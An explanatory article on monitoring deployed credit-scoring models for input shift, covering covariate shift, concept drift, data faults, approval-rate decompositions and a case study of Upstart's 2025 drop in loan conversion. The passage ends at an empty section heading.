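# Monitoring deployed machine-learning models for input shift and its effect on decisions

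## What input shift is and how a score becomes a decision

A machine-learning model that scores people or events learns from past cases, such as loans a bank made years ago or card payments that turned out to be fraudulent. Once an organisation starts using the model, new cases may stop resembling the old ones. Input shift is a difference between the distribution of the model's recorded inputs in production, meaning the data it receives in use, and their distribution in the reference data, usually the training data or an early period of use that the operator knows to be sound. Monitoring for input shift means comparing the two distributions at regular intervals. The comparison matters because the organisation bases its decisions on scores that the model computes from these inputs.

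An invented lender that makes personal loans is a good example of how this works, because every step from application to decision is explicit.

### From application to outcome

An applicant fills in a form, and the lender adds data from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. Typical inputs are income, time in the current job and the number of recent credit enquiries. The model computes a score from these inputs. Traditional scorecards add up points for each answer, and a high total usually means low risk. The invented lender's model instead outputs a probability of default, so a high score means high risk. Default here means three missed payments within twelve months, which *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives as the usual definition.

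A lender turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes from approve to decline. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US bank supervisor's manual for its examiners, describes choosing a cut-off as balancing approvals against losses, because a looser cut-off brings in more borrowers and more defaults. The invented lender approves everyone whose predicted probability of default is below 10%. Its approval rate is the number of approved applications divided by all applications scored. Some banks send a band of scores to a human reviewer, but this lender does not, so any score that crosses 10% changes the decision. The lender learns whether the prediction was any good only by seeing whether the borrower defaults over the next twelve months.

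A cut-off stated as a probability works only if the probabilities are right. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a lender takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default probability of 5%, to use an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, about five should default within the year. (With so few customers, eight or more defaults would turn up by chance about one time in eight, so a real check needs far more loans.)

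Calibration is separate from ranking, and a model can keep one while losing the other. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on 2013 loans from Lending Club, a US online lender with public loan records, and applied them to loans from 2016. The ranking held up. Given one defaulter and one repayer at random, their logistic regression put the defaulter at higher risk about 65% of the time in 2016, against 64% in 2013. But the default rate in the data had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by seven or eight percentage points on average. That error doesn't affect a lender that takes the thousand best applicants, because it uses only the ranking, but it does affect one that approves everyone with a predicted default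 risk under 10%.

The cause of the gap is unclear. The data set contains only loans that had been repaid or had defaulted by some undocumented date. A loan that defaults can close early, while one repaid on schedule stays open to the end of its term, so the 2016 loans may look worse than they were. Shoeibi and colleagues could not separate that effect from a real change in borrowers.

### Input shift, covariate shift and concept drift

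Write X for an applicant's recorded inputs and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for default. Write P for the reference distribution and Q for the production distribution, the letters that Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), in *ShapShift*, use in presenting a general method for explaining why a model's average prediction has moved. P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is among the reference applicants. P(Y | X) describes how often applicants with given inputs default. Then:

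- Input shift: P(X) ≠ Q(X).
- Covariate shift: P(X) ≠ Q(X), while P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X).
- Concept drift: P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X), whether or not P(X) has changed as well.

A simplified version of the lender's model has a single input, a flag for anyone with more than two credit enquiries in the last two months. In the reference data, 10% of applicants carry the flag, and 12% of them default. Of the other 90%, 4% default. The lender has these figures from a period when it lent to both groups. The model therefore predicts 12% for a flagged applicant and 4% for anyone else, an average of 4.8% across all applicants. At the 10% cut-off, the lender declines the flagged applicants and approves the rest.

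Now suppose a rival closes and its customers, many of them searching hard for credit, apply here instead. The flagged share rises to 25%, but flagged applicants still default at 12% and the others at 4%, so this is covariate shift. The average prediction correctly rises to 6.0%, and the approval rate drops from 90% to 75%, though the model is as accurate for each group as it was before.

Real models have many inputs and behave less predictably. Wang (2026) points out in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* that applicants can move into a region where the training data were thin, and the model may then predict badly even though the relation between inputs and default has not changed. Finding only covariate shift therefore does not show that the model is still reliable.

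In an example of concept drift, the applicants stay the same but living costs jump. The flagged share stays at 10%, but flagged applicants now default at a rate of 18% and the others at 6%. The model's inputs haven't changed, so it still predicts an average default rate of 4.8% and the lender still approves 90% of applicants, but the true default rate among all applicants is now 7.2%.

Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, documented a change in what a credit score meant for US car loans. During the pandemic, income support and forbearance (permission to pause payments) raised many people's credit scores, and the share of borrowers in the subprime category, the lowest, fell from about 23% to 18%. The borrowers who remained subprime were riskier on average. The overdue share of subprime car-loan balances rose from 12% at the end of 2019 to 15% in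 the third quarter of 2023. When the researchers froze each borrower's score at its value from the end of 2019, the 2023 figure was about 10%. Some of that gap would probably appear in any period, because a score nearly four years old separates borrowers by risk less well than a recent one. Still, a subprime score no longer indicated the same level of risk. The inputs had also shifted in this case, so someone monitoring them would at least have had a warning.

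### When the records change and the applicants do not

Every input so far has matched the facts about the applicant, but in practice the lender sees only what forms, bureaus and its own software put on file. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) builds its account of monitoring on the distinction between the true facts about an applicant, T, and the recorded inputs, X. An input shift can come from a population change, a data fault, or both in the same month. In a population change, the people or events being scored have changed, so P(T) ≠ Q(T). In a data fault, the same facts are on file in a different form because someone records, joins or computes them differently, so P(X | T) ≠ Q(X | T).

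The enquiry flag comes from an example by du Pisanie and colleagues. A new credit provider enters the market and scores the whole population for marketing purposes, which leaves an enquiry on every file. Everyone then appears to be searching for credit a little harder than before, though their behaviour and risk haven't changed.

In the one-input model, an extra enquiry pushes only applicants who already had two over the threshold. Suppose these applicants make up 15% of the total and default at a rate of 5%. The flagged share rises from 10% to 25%, as it did when the rival closed, so the two events are indistinguishable from the model's input and output alone. The table compares them with the other cases, using the default rates that would appear if every applicant got a loan.

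| Case | Flagged share | Average prediction | Approval rate | Default rate, flagged | Default rate, not flagged | Default rate, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 10% | 4.8% | 90% | 12% | 4% | 4.8% |
| Rival closes (covariate shift) | 25% | 6.0% | 75% | 12% | 4% | 6.0% |
| Marketing enquiries (data fault) | 25% | 6.0% | 75% | 7.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Living costs jump (concept drift) | 10% | 4.8% | 90% | 18% | 6% | 7.2% |

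In the marketing case, the lender turns away 15% of its applicants, whom it would have wanted to accept because their risk is only 5%. Du Pisanie and colleagues say such an influence has no true effect on the model's accuracy, and they leave it out of their analysis. That is hard to accept, because the model now predicts a 12% risk for flagged applicants, well above the true 7.8%. The old relation between enquiries and default may still hold for enquiries that applicants cause themselves, but the model receives the total, so P(Y | X) has changed although P(Y | T) has not. Someone who looked only at recorded inputs and outcomes would call this concept drift, and might retrain the model when it would be better to remove the marketing enquiries from the count.

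"Fault" is a slightly unfair word here, since no software broke and the count is correct as a count. The example also depends on local rules. In the United States, according to the CFPB's *What is a credit inquiry?*, prescreening enquiries by prospective lenders do not affect credit scores, and other companies that buy the report cannot see them. (The CFPB is the US consumer finance regulator.)

The FDIC manual describes a similar problem with American banks that did not report customers' credit limits to the bureaus. A scoring model might then use the highest balance ever drawn in place of the missing limit. Someone who owes $1,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit, and has never owed more than $1,250, would appear to be using 80% of the available credit instead of 20%, and the score may fall.

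Simpler faults have the same effect. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. When some users' identifiers stop matching, the join to their listening records fails and the software fills in zeros. Those users look inactive, and so likely to cancel, even though they are listening as much as ever. Distinguishing this fault from a real drop in listening requires evidence from outside the shifted inputs, such as logs of the join.

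### What the lender can know before defaults appear

The lender monitors inputs largely because it has to wait to compare predicted defaults with actual ones. This wait is the outcome delay, the time between a decision and the event that shows whether the prediction was right. For the invented lender it is twelve months. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives 12 to 36 months for consumer credit generally and 30 to 180 days for fraud. Some defaults show sooner, because a borrower who misses the first three payments has defaulted by month three. But a loan counts as good only after the full year. By the time the lender can judge January's decisions properly, it has made another year of loans with the same model.

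A lender sees repayment only from people it lends to, so it never learns whether declined applicants would have repaid. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The outcomes of the other 5,780 are unknown. A larger share of outcomes was missing for new customers, because the bank accepted only 6.5% of them, compared with 63.4% of existing customers. At Lending Club in 2014, the lowest credit score on any funded loan was 662. Two thirds of declined applications had scores below that, and waiting longer would not have produced any repayment records at those scores.

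Lenders try to fill in the missing outcomes with reject inference, which means estimating how declined applicants would have performed. According to the FDIC manual, it would cost a bank too much to lend to people it would otherwise refuse just to improve the model, so the bank makes assumptions instead. One way to make such estimates more reliable requires a characteristic that predicts repayment but has no further influence on approval once the repayment outcome and the other inputs are fixed. Bücker looked for one in both data sets and found none that was usable. This is not very surprising, because a lender builds its approval rule from whatever predicts repayment.

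The one-input lender declines everyone with a flag, so it never observes how often they would default, and that rate is where the rival's closure and the marketing enquiries differ most (12% against 7.8%). After a year it can compare only the approved loans, which default at 4.0% in one case and 3.8% in the other. With 7,500 loans, chance alone typically moves such a rate by about 0.2 points, so the lender still would not know which of the two had happened.

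Inputs, however, are available for every applicant on the day of application, which is why they are worth monitoring. US bank supervisors treat this as a separate task. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026 distinguishes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened, from ongoing monitoring, which checks whether the model still performs as expected as clients, markets and the relevance of the data change.

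An alarm on the inputs is not enough to answer that second question. Du Pisanie and colleagues stress that it does not show whether the applicants or the records have changed. Its size also does not indicate how much damage there is. Leest and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies of production systems, describe the correlation between such alarms and performance loss as weak. A whole group of inputs can go missing with little effect if the model hardly uses them.

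A lack of alerts doesn't prove that a model still works well, either. Solozobov took 1.37 million Lending Club loans, changed the relation between inputs and default while leaving the inputs as they were, and ran four monitors based on inputs and scores. None of their readings changed, and none could have, because the monitors don't use outcomes. The experiment therefore mostly confirms a point of logic. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) formally states that, without outcomes, concept drift is detectable only when the input distribution changes with it.

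The lender learns from an alarm, months before any default, that its applicants or their records no longer match the reference data, and which inputs differ. It can also calculate the effect on its own decisions immediately, because it has the model and the new applications, and neither the average score nor the approval rate depends on who eventually repays.

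## How a shift in applicants changes scores and approval rates

To find out what a shift has done to its decisions, the lender scores the current applications and counts how many clear the cut-off. In symbols, its approval rate is Q(f(X) < 10%), the probability that an applicant from the production distribution Q gets a predicted default risk f(X) below 10%. The reference approval rate is P(f(X) < 10%). Both expressions contain the same model and the same cut-off, so a difference between them can only come from the inputs. (If the lender has changed the model or the cut-off in the meantime, it should first rescore the reference applications under the current rules.)

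### Segment shares and approval rates

The one-input model in the earlier examples approved 90% of reference applicants. The lender's full model has many more inputs and is much stricter, approving 56.5% of the 10,000 applications received in the reference month. The table groups applicants as Bewley and colleagues do, by whether they have a job and, if they do, whether they earn less than $50,000. By the current month, layoffs in the area have changed who applies.

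| Segment | Approval rate, both months | Share, reference | Share, current | Approvals, reference | Approvals, current | Contribution to the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, $50,000 or more | 80% | 50% | 40% | 4,000 | 3,200 | −2.350 |
| Employed, under $50,000 | 45% | 30% | 35% | 1,350 | 1,575 | −0.575 |
| Not employed | 15% | 20% | 25% | 300 | 375 | −2.075 |
| All applicants | 56.5%, then 51.5% | 100% | 100% | 5,650 | 5,150 | −5.000 |

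The approval rate falls to 51.5%, which means 500 fewer approvals a month, even though the model is unchanged and every segment is approved at the same rate as before. Chance typically moves a rate based on 10,000 applications by only half a point, so it doesn't explain this drop.

The last column comes from a method that demographers use to compare death rates in populations of different ages. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe its origin in a 1955 paper by the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa. The method splits a change in an overall rate into a mix part, which comes from the segment shares, and a within-segment part, which comes from the rates inside the segments. Let p and q be a segment's share of applications in the reference data and in production, a and b its approval rates in the two periods, and A the overall reference approval rate. Then, adding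 up over the segments:

- Mix part = Σ (q − p)(a − A)
- Within-segment part = Σ q(b − a)

Zhou, Janzing and colleagues at Amazon (2026) use this version to explain changes in business figures in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*. Subtracting A does not affect the total, because the changes in shares add up to zero, but it makes the separate lines easier to interpret. Without it, the growth in applicants who are not employed would seem to have raised the approval rate by 0.75 points, only because the lender approves a few of them.

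So far the within-segment part is zero. Now suppose the lower earners also have more credit enquiries than before, and the lender approves 40% of them instead of 45%. The overall rate drops to 49.75%. The mix part is still −5.0 points, and the within-segment part is −1.75. Kitagawa averaged the weights of the two periods, which gives −5.125 and −1.625. A lender can also use the reference weights for both parts and report the remaining −0.25 as an interaction. None of these methods is clearly the correct one, but a lender that switches between them will see changes in the parts that come only from the switch.

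The method needs only shares and rates, so a team without access to individual applications can use it too.

With a fixed model and a fixed cut-off, the within-segment part depends on how finely the lender draws its segments. If all applicants in each segment had identical inputs, the model would approve either all of them or none, and the whole change in the approval rate would come from the mix of segments. A large within-segment part therefore means that some input not used to define the segments has shifted, in this case enquiries.

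Default rates, unlike scores and approval rates, can also change because borrowers with the same inputs start to behave differently. *Quantiles of Heterogeneous Coefficients in Observed Populations* (Galvao, Hounyo and Lin, 2026) compared groups of mortgages from different periods at fixed credit scores. The share of loans that fell behind within 24 months dropped at more than three quarters of the scores. The 10th percentile of these reductions was 0.3 percentage points, and the 90th was 6.4. A larger share of high-scoring borrowers could not alone have caused these reductions.

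A change in the mix of applicants can also move the average score when nobody's own score has changed. FICO (2026) reports in the Fall edition of *FICO Score Credit Insights* that the average score on new mortgages rose from 741 to 743 in a year, and suggests that falling interest rates brought homeowners with good credit back to refinance.

The split cannot be calculated for a segment that did not exist in the reference period. In explaining why a model has become worse at separating good borrowers from bad, Wang counts new and vanished segments separately from changes in mix, and approval rates need the same treatment. Suppose a comparison website starts sending applications to the lender and soon supplies 10% of the total, and the lender approves 30% of these. If the approval rate for the other 90% stays at 56.5%, the overall rate drops by 2.65 points. The lender has no earlier rate for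 website applicants, so it should report that drop separately and monitor the new channel on its own.

### Where applicants stand relative to the cut-off

Segments show which applicants have become more common, but the effect of a change in scores on the approval rate depends on how many applicants are close to the cut-off. In the next examples, the lender converts its probabilities to a points scale on which a high score means low risk. It approves everyone at or above the cut-off. The scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 650 and a standard deviation of 60.

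| Cut-off | What changes | Approval rate before | Approval rate after | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Mean falls from 650 to 640 | 56.6% | 50.0% | −6.6 |
| 540 | Mean falls from 650 to 640 | 96.7% | 95.2% | −1.4 |
| 700 | Standard deviation rises from 60 to 80 | 20.2% | 26.6% | +6.4 |
| 600 | Standard deviation rises from 60 to 80 | 79.8% | 73.4% | −6.4 |

The same 10-point fall in the mean reduces the number of approvals by more than four times as much at a cut-off of 640 as at 540. When every score drops by 10 points, the applicants who lose approval are those who would have scored less than 10 points above the cut-off, and far more applicants score between 640 and 650 than between 540 and 550. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) shows that, for any continuous distribution, a uniform shift changes the share above a threshold by the area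 under the density curve next to that threshold.

Lowering every score by 10 points has the same effect on approvals as raising the cut-off by 10, so the drop in approvals has a simple upper limit. In a lending example, *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that a change in cut-off affects only applicants who score between the old value and the new one, and that their share cannot exceed the peak density of scores multiplied by the size of the change. For the invented lender, the density peaks at about 0.66% of applicants per point, so a 10-point shift can lower the approval rate by at most about 6.6 percentage points. With a cut-off of 640, the drop is close to that limit. Real shifts rarely move everyone equally, but counting the applicants just above the cut-off is still a quick guide to how sensitive the approval rate is to a shift.

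A small change in the approval rate can mean a large proportional change in the number of applicants refused. At the 540 cut-off, the share of applicants the lender declines rises from 3.3% to 4.8%, an increase of more than 40%.

### Stable averages and offsetting shifts

In the lower half of the table, the mean stays at 650 while the spread widens, so a monitor that tracked only the average score would miss the change. The wider spread puts more applicants at both extremes. A lender therefore approves more people if its cut-off is above the mean and fewer if it is below. At a cut-off of exactly 650, the approval rate would stay at 50%.

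US credit scores have changed somewhat like this. In its 2025 report, FICO found that the national average had fallen by one point since April 2021, while the median had risen by five. The share of people scoring between 600 and 749 had fallen from 38.1% to 33.8%, with more people at both ends of the scale.

Shifts in two inputs can also cancel out, leaving the average score unchanged. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that an analyst who looks only at the average predicted default probability will then wrongly conclude that the population and all its characteristics are stable. Suppose marketing enquiries lower the invented lender's average score by six points while higher incomes among applicants raise it by six, so the average stays at 650. If the credit bureau later removes the marketing enquiries, the average rises to 656 and, at a cut-off of 640 with the same spread, the approval rate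 rises from 56.6% to 60.5%. Someone looking for a change in that month's applicants will not find one, because incomes rose earlier.

Approval rates can hide offsetting changes in the same way. Suppose that, after the shift in segment shares that lowered the approval rate by five points, the remaining higher earners have unusually clean credit records, so the lender approves 92.5% of them instead of 80%. The overall rate returns to 56.5%, but the lender now approves 3,700 higher earners instead of 4,000, and 1,950 people from the other two segments instead of 1,650. This change in the mix of borrowers matters if the lender's predictions are less reliable for some segments than for others.

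### Applicants unlike those in the training data

The approval rate is an exact measure of the lender's decisions, but it doesn't show whether the scores are accurate. In the reference month, the lender approved 4,000 higher earners and only 300 people without a job, so it will have few repayment records for people without a job. When that group grows from 20% to 25% of applicants, the model makes more of its predictions about the people for whom it has the least repayment data.

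*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lender that trains its model only on applicants it has accepted. Applicants as a whole were most concentrated between −3 and 1 on one input, but no accepted applicant had a value in that range. The model's scores were too optimistic. The loans it would approve had a default rate of about 1.4% when measured on previously accepted applicants, but 21% on a representative sample.

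That alarming gap arose in a harsh simulated market, where only 30% of applicants were good risks. The researchers also had real data from the lender Monedo, including loans it had approved at random. In that data, estimates based on accepted applicants typically missed the true default rate by about 3.6 percentage points, which is still a lot for a lender with thin margins.

A model's predictions outside its training range depend partly on its type. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026), a study of ships' fuel use, describes the difference. Tree-based models sort cases into groups by a series of questions and give each group a fixed value, so beyond the training range they return the value they learned at its edge. Neural networks continue the trend in a straight line. If nobody in the lender's training data had more than eight recent enquiries, a tree-based model would treat an applicant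 with 20 like one with eight. A neural network might predict a much higher risk, but neither prediction would be based on data about such applicants.

The harm from inputs outside the training range varies a lot. In *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026), a tree-based model failed badly when one input reached 15.3, because the highest value in training was 7.5. Its R², a measure that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, was −12 for one quantity and −113 for another. The paper recommends neural networks where extreme events are likely, but its evidence is a test set containing one exceptionally bad day, and extrapolating in a straight line can also be wrong. In the shipping study, extrapolation had too small an effect to be the main explanation for the models' errors.

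The same study measures how far a case lies from the training data with the squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), where x is the case's inputs, μ the training averages and Σ the matrix of training variances and covariances. A deviation counts for more in directions where the training data vary little. The lender could track the share of applicants further out than 95% of the training cases, which should be about 5% if nothing has shifted. It shouldn't treat this share as an estimate of error, though, because in the shipping data the distances corresponded poorly to the tree-based models' mistakes.

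Some applicants are also hard to score because their own credit files contain little information. In FICO's Fall 2026 data, about 22% of people scoring 620 to 679, and 25% of those scoring 680 to 739, had fewer than three credit accounts on file or less than three years of history. A lender with a cut-off in that range decides many borderline cases on limited information.

### From approvals to price, take-up and revenue

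Approved applicants can decline the loan, and many lenders also use the score to set the interest rate. After the shift in segment shares, the invented lender's approved applicants are somewhat riskier on average, so it quotes them higher rates and fewer accept. The table is based on an average loan of $8,000 and, for simplicity, no repayment of the balance during the first year.

| | Reference month | Current month |
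|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 5,650 | 5,150 |
| Share of offers that applicants accept | 70% | 68% |
| New loans | 3,955 | 3,502 |
| Amount lent | $31.6 million | $28.0 million |
| Average interest rate | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| First year's interest | $3.80 million | $3.50 million |

Approvals fall by 8.8%, the amount lent by 11.5% and interest by 7.8%. Interest falls least because the higher price of the loans partly offsets the drop in lending. Whether the lender is worse off also depends on its expected losses, and calculating those requires estimates of default.

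Total lending is the number of approvals multiplied by the average amount per approval, and Zhou and colleagues give a rule for splitting a change in such a product between its factors. The lender's approvals fell by 500 from 5,650 and the average amount fell from $5,600 to $5,440, so lending fell by $3.62 million. The 500 lost approvals, at $5,440 each, account for $2.72 million of the fall. The $160 drop per approval, across the original 5,650, accounts for the other $0.90 million. Repeating such splits produces a tree of figures, from revenue at the top to segment shares at the bottom. Zhou and colleagues built one with more than 130 figures.

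These trees are quick to compute and easy to read, but they treat the branches as independent. In this example they would list lower take-up as a cause in its own right, although the higher price caused it. The order of the steps also affects the amounts. (Shapley values avoid choosing an order by averaging over all of them.)

Pricing also makes calibration more important. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift* points out that a model whose probabilities have drifted can misprice risk while its ranking of borrowers still looks fine.

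### When a fall in approvals is the right response

If the layoffs are real and people with given inputs still default as often as before, the lender should want the five-point fall in approvals, because more applicants now have a predicted risk above the 10% it is willing to accept. Lowering the standard to restore the old approval rate would mean lending to people it had previously decided to refuse. In the points example, when the applicants' mean score drops from 650 to 640, moving the cut-off from 640 to 630 restores the 56.6% approval rate by accepting riskier applicants who score between 630 and 640.

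Now suppose there were no layoffs, but a payroll data feed has failed for 1,000 higher earners. The lender's system records 500 of them as earning less than $50,000 and 500 as not employed, so the recorded shares again move to 40%, 35% and 25%. If the lender approves these people at the rates of their recorded segments, it approves 225 of the first 500 and 75 of the second, or 300 in total, instead of the 800 it would have approved with correct records. The approval rate falls by the same five points and the mix part of the split is the same, but this time the lender has turned away 500 people because their records were wrong.

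As with the marketing enquiries, recorded inputs alone cannot show whether the fall in approvals is right. Upstart, a US lending platform covered in the next section, faced this question.

Some shifts combine a real change in people's behavior with a change in how it is recorded. US credit files showed no new federal student loan delinquencies from March 2020 until February 2025, first because the government had paused payments and then because it delayed reporting missed ones. When reporting resumed, FICO found that 6.1 million people had a delinquency added within three months, and that their scores fell by 69 points on average. Part of that fall came from the change in recording, since some of these people had already missed payments that didn't appear on their files. But the new information was relevant to risk, because FICO's Fall 2026 edition reports that people with a recent student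 loan delinquency also fell behind more often on cards, cars, personal loans and mortgages. Their earlier scores were therefore probably too high, although this doesn't establish that 69 points was the right correction.

### Larger changes for some groups

The national average score fell by only two points in the year to April 2025. People with newly reported student loan delinquencies made up 3.1% of everyone with a score, and their average score fell 69 points between January and April, from 617 to 548. That drop alone was enough to lower the national average by about two points (3.1% of 69), which matches the whole national decline, although the periods differ. A lender with a cut-off between 548 and 617 would have approved a typical member of this group before the drop and refused them after it.

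In its Spring 2026 edition, FICO (2026) reports that 14.4% of consumers aged 18 to 29 had lost 50 points or more over the previous year, compared with 10.1% of all consumers.

An overall approval rate can hide the same kind of difference. Suppose 20% of the invented lender's applicants are under 30, and their approval rate falls from 50% to 30%. If the rate for everyone else falls from 58.1% to 56.9%, the overall rate falls from 56.5% to 51.5%. The under-30s account for 400 of the 500 lost approvals, but the overall rate would be the same if both groups' rates had fallen by five points.

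A shift that changes everyone's score equally can still change approval rates more in one group than in another. With a cut-off of 640, a 10-point fall in scores lowers the approval rate by 6.6 percentage points in a group with a mean score of 650. In a group with a mean of 740 and the same spread, the rate falls by only 1.9 percentage points, because most members score far above the cut-off.

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tracked gaps between racial groups in the rate of favourable decisions over several test years. The gaps ranged from about one to three percentage points and changed most in 2020 and 2021, the years for which the researchers simulated a recession. The paper takes this as confirmation that input shift directly affects fairness. A correlation in partly simulated data is too weak to confirm a direct effect, though the arithmetic above shows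 how one can arise.

Gaps of that size are also hard to measure. With 2,000 applicants under 30 and 8,000 older ones, the difference between their monthly approval rates typically varies by about 1.2 points by chance. The hypothetical lender would notice a 20-point drop among applicants under 30 at once, but it would need several months of data to confirm a change of one or two points.

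## Three documented shifts and their effect on decisions

The invented lender could rescore its applications, but outsiders cannot do this for a real organisation. They usually have only a few published totals and the managers' explanations. Upstart, a US company whose models approve and price loans for more than 100 banks and credit unions, disclosed more than most about a fall in its lending in 2025. The return of student loan delinquencies to US credit reports that year and the sepsis alerts of spring 2020 are less well documented, but they show other kinds of shift.

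### Upstart's third quarter of 2025

On November 4, 2025, Upstart (2025) reported that it had arranged 428,056 loans between July and September, 91% of them without human involvement. Its managers told investors that applications had passed two million, over 30% more than in the previous quarter and the most in over three years (*UPST Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). But the conversion rate had fallen from 23.9% to 20.6%.

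Upstart calculates its conversion rate by dividing the number of loans made by the number of rate enquiries it considers legitimate, so someone who turns down an offer lowers the rate as much as someone the model refuses. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) mistakenly describes the rate as reflecting the number of loans approved.

The Upstart Macro Index, which compares default rates with those of similar borrowers before the pandemic, moved first. It rose by almost 0.2 points during the quarter before falling back. For scale, the chief financial officer, Sanjay Datta, put the index for subprime borrowers at about 1.2 or 1.3. Upstart's system compares recent repayments with those predicted for borrowers with the same characteristics, and adjusts its predictions when the two differ. As a result, Upstart refused more applicants, charged others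 more and sometimes offered smaller loans.

The episode therefore involved apparent concept drift as well as input shift. Borrowers with given characteristics seemed to have become riskier, and Upstart's system was responding to that change. Unlike the invented lender's fixed model, it could give two identical applicants different answers in June and August.

Datta also mentioned that borrowers were repaying their loans faster. He considered this a good sign for credit in the long run, but a loan repaid early earns less interest to cover defaults, so the model raised its rates. Higher rates discourage applicants from accepting loans, so faster repayment may have lowered conversion.

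Upstart's fee revenue then came in at $259 million, about 6% less than it had planned. The shortfall was hard to see in total revenue because Upstart earned more interest than expected on loans it was holding itself. Total revenue was $277 million, only 1% below the $280 million that analysts expected, according to American Banker.

### What the lower conversion rate cost

Dividing 428,056 loans by 20.6% gives about 2.08 million enquiries. At the second quarter's rate of 23.9%, the same enquiries would have produced about 497,000 loans, or 69,000 more. At an average of $6,670 each, the additional loans would have totalled about $460 million.

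Except for the conversion rate, the second-quarter figures in the table are approximate. They are the third-quarter figures divided by the growth rates Upstart gave.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries | 1.56 million | 2.08 million | +33% |
| Conversion rate | 23.9% | 20.6% | −14% |
| Loans | 372,000 | 428,000 | +15% |
| Average loan | $7,580 | $6,670 | −12% |
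| Amount lent | $2.82 billion | $2.85 billion | +1% |

Enquiries to Upstart rose by a third, but lending hardly grew. Smaller loans limited growth almost as much as lower conversion did. Upstart attributed the smaller loans to borrowers asking for less, a more cautious model, and a shift towards products with lower amounts. An estimate based only on the number of loans not made therefore leaves out part of the model's effect.

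It may also include effects the model did not cause, such as a change of definition. Upstart began counting enquiries about home loans in the third quarter, whereas before it had counted only the resulting loans. Upstart says including the enquiries earlier would have lowered past conversion rates by less than half a percentage point. If the second-quarter rate was 23.4% under the new definition, the estimated number of missing loans falls from 69,000 to about 58,000.

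A change in the mix of applicants could matter much more. Suppose 1.56 million of the third quarter's enquiries came from people like those of the second quarter, and still converted at 23.9%. They would have produced about 372,000 loans. The other 520,000 enquiries would have produced the remaining 56,000, a conversion rate of about 11%. Overall conversion would have fallen to 20.6% without any tightening by the model. This is an extreme case, and nobody at Upstart claimed it happened, but the published totals alone can't rule it out.

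The managers' accounts differ slightly on this point. Dave Girouard, then chief executive, called the stricter model the dominant cause and said no other factor was at work. Paul Gu, then chief technology officer, agreed that approvals were the main cause but said the mix of applicants also affects conversion. He acknowledged that Upstart had ended up marketing to people somewhat less likely to be approved under the stricter model. Upstart had also introduced a new way of targeting its direct marketing during the quarter. When asked about borrowers with high credit scores, Datta also mentioned competition from other lenders.

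The effect also differed between groups. According to Girouard, borrowers with the best credit paid slightly higher rates, while refusals were concentrated among those with the worst credit. A single conversion rate combines the drop in accepted offers in the first group with the drop in approvals in the second.

Upstart could separate these effects much better than outsiders. It could rescore the third quarter's applications with the second quarter's calibration and count how many decisions change. This would isolate the model's effect on approvals, though the company would still have to estimate how many of the extra applicants would have accepted their offers. Management gave no such figure on the call.

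### Working as designed, or overreacting

Girouard told investors that the system was "behaving exactly as it was designed". Later in the same call he said it was "maybe overreacting", and that he preferred a model that overreacts to one that underreacts. These descriptions can both be true, because a system designed to respond quickly to recent repayments will sometimes respond to noise.

Gu attributed the noise to sampling error. Upstart has many borrowers, but they are a small sample of the economy, so their repayments can worsen by chance. Halving this kind of error by simple averaging takes four times as many loans, which may mean waiting months longer. A lender that waits is less likely to tighten lending for no reason, but it makes more bad loans when the risk really has risen.

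Upstart said it had found ways to cut the measurement error by about half without giving up the fast response. It expected this to halve the unwanted month-to-month swings in conversion caused by calibration. Conversion can still move with the economy, the applicants and the price of loans. Upstart did not explain the technique in enough detail for outsiders to check it.

Several analysts doubted the explanation. John Hecht of the investment bank Jefferies wrote that it was "confusing to us" and contrasted with the overall market. On the call, an analyst said that almost every other lender he followed had reported good volumes and improving credit. Gu replied that other lenders' figures lag because lenders often count a loan as lost only months after the first missed payment, and because new loans obscure the trend. He said Upstart's system could detect a general change three to six months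 earlier.

That reply was reasonable when he gave it, but it implies that other lenders' losses should have risen later if the warning was real. The managers seemed to doubt this, since they saw no material deterioration in consumer credit. Girouard declined to call the episode a false negative, but a few minutes later Gu said that, with hindsight, one could perhaps call it "a bit of a false negative".

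The index's return to lower levels could have followed either a chance fluctuation or a real rise in risk that lasted two months. To determine which occurred, Upstart would have to compare the repayments of people who borrowed in those months with its predictions before and after the adjustment.

The fee shortfall reflects both the model's sensitivity to the index and a forecast that allowed too little for it. Managers assumed a stable index in their fourth-quarter forecast, as they said they had done before. A company whose approvals depend on a volatile index could instead publish a forecast range, calculated by running its applications through the model at several values of the index.

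### The lawsuit and later results

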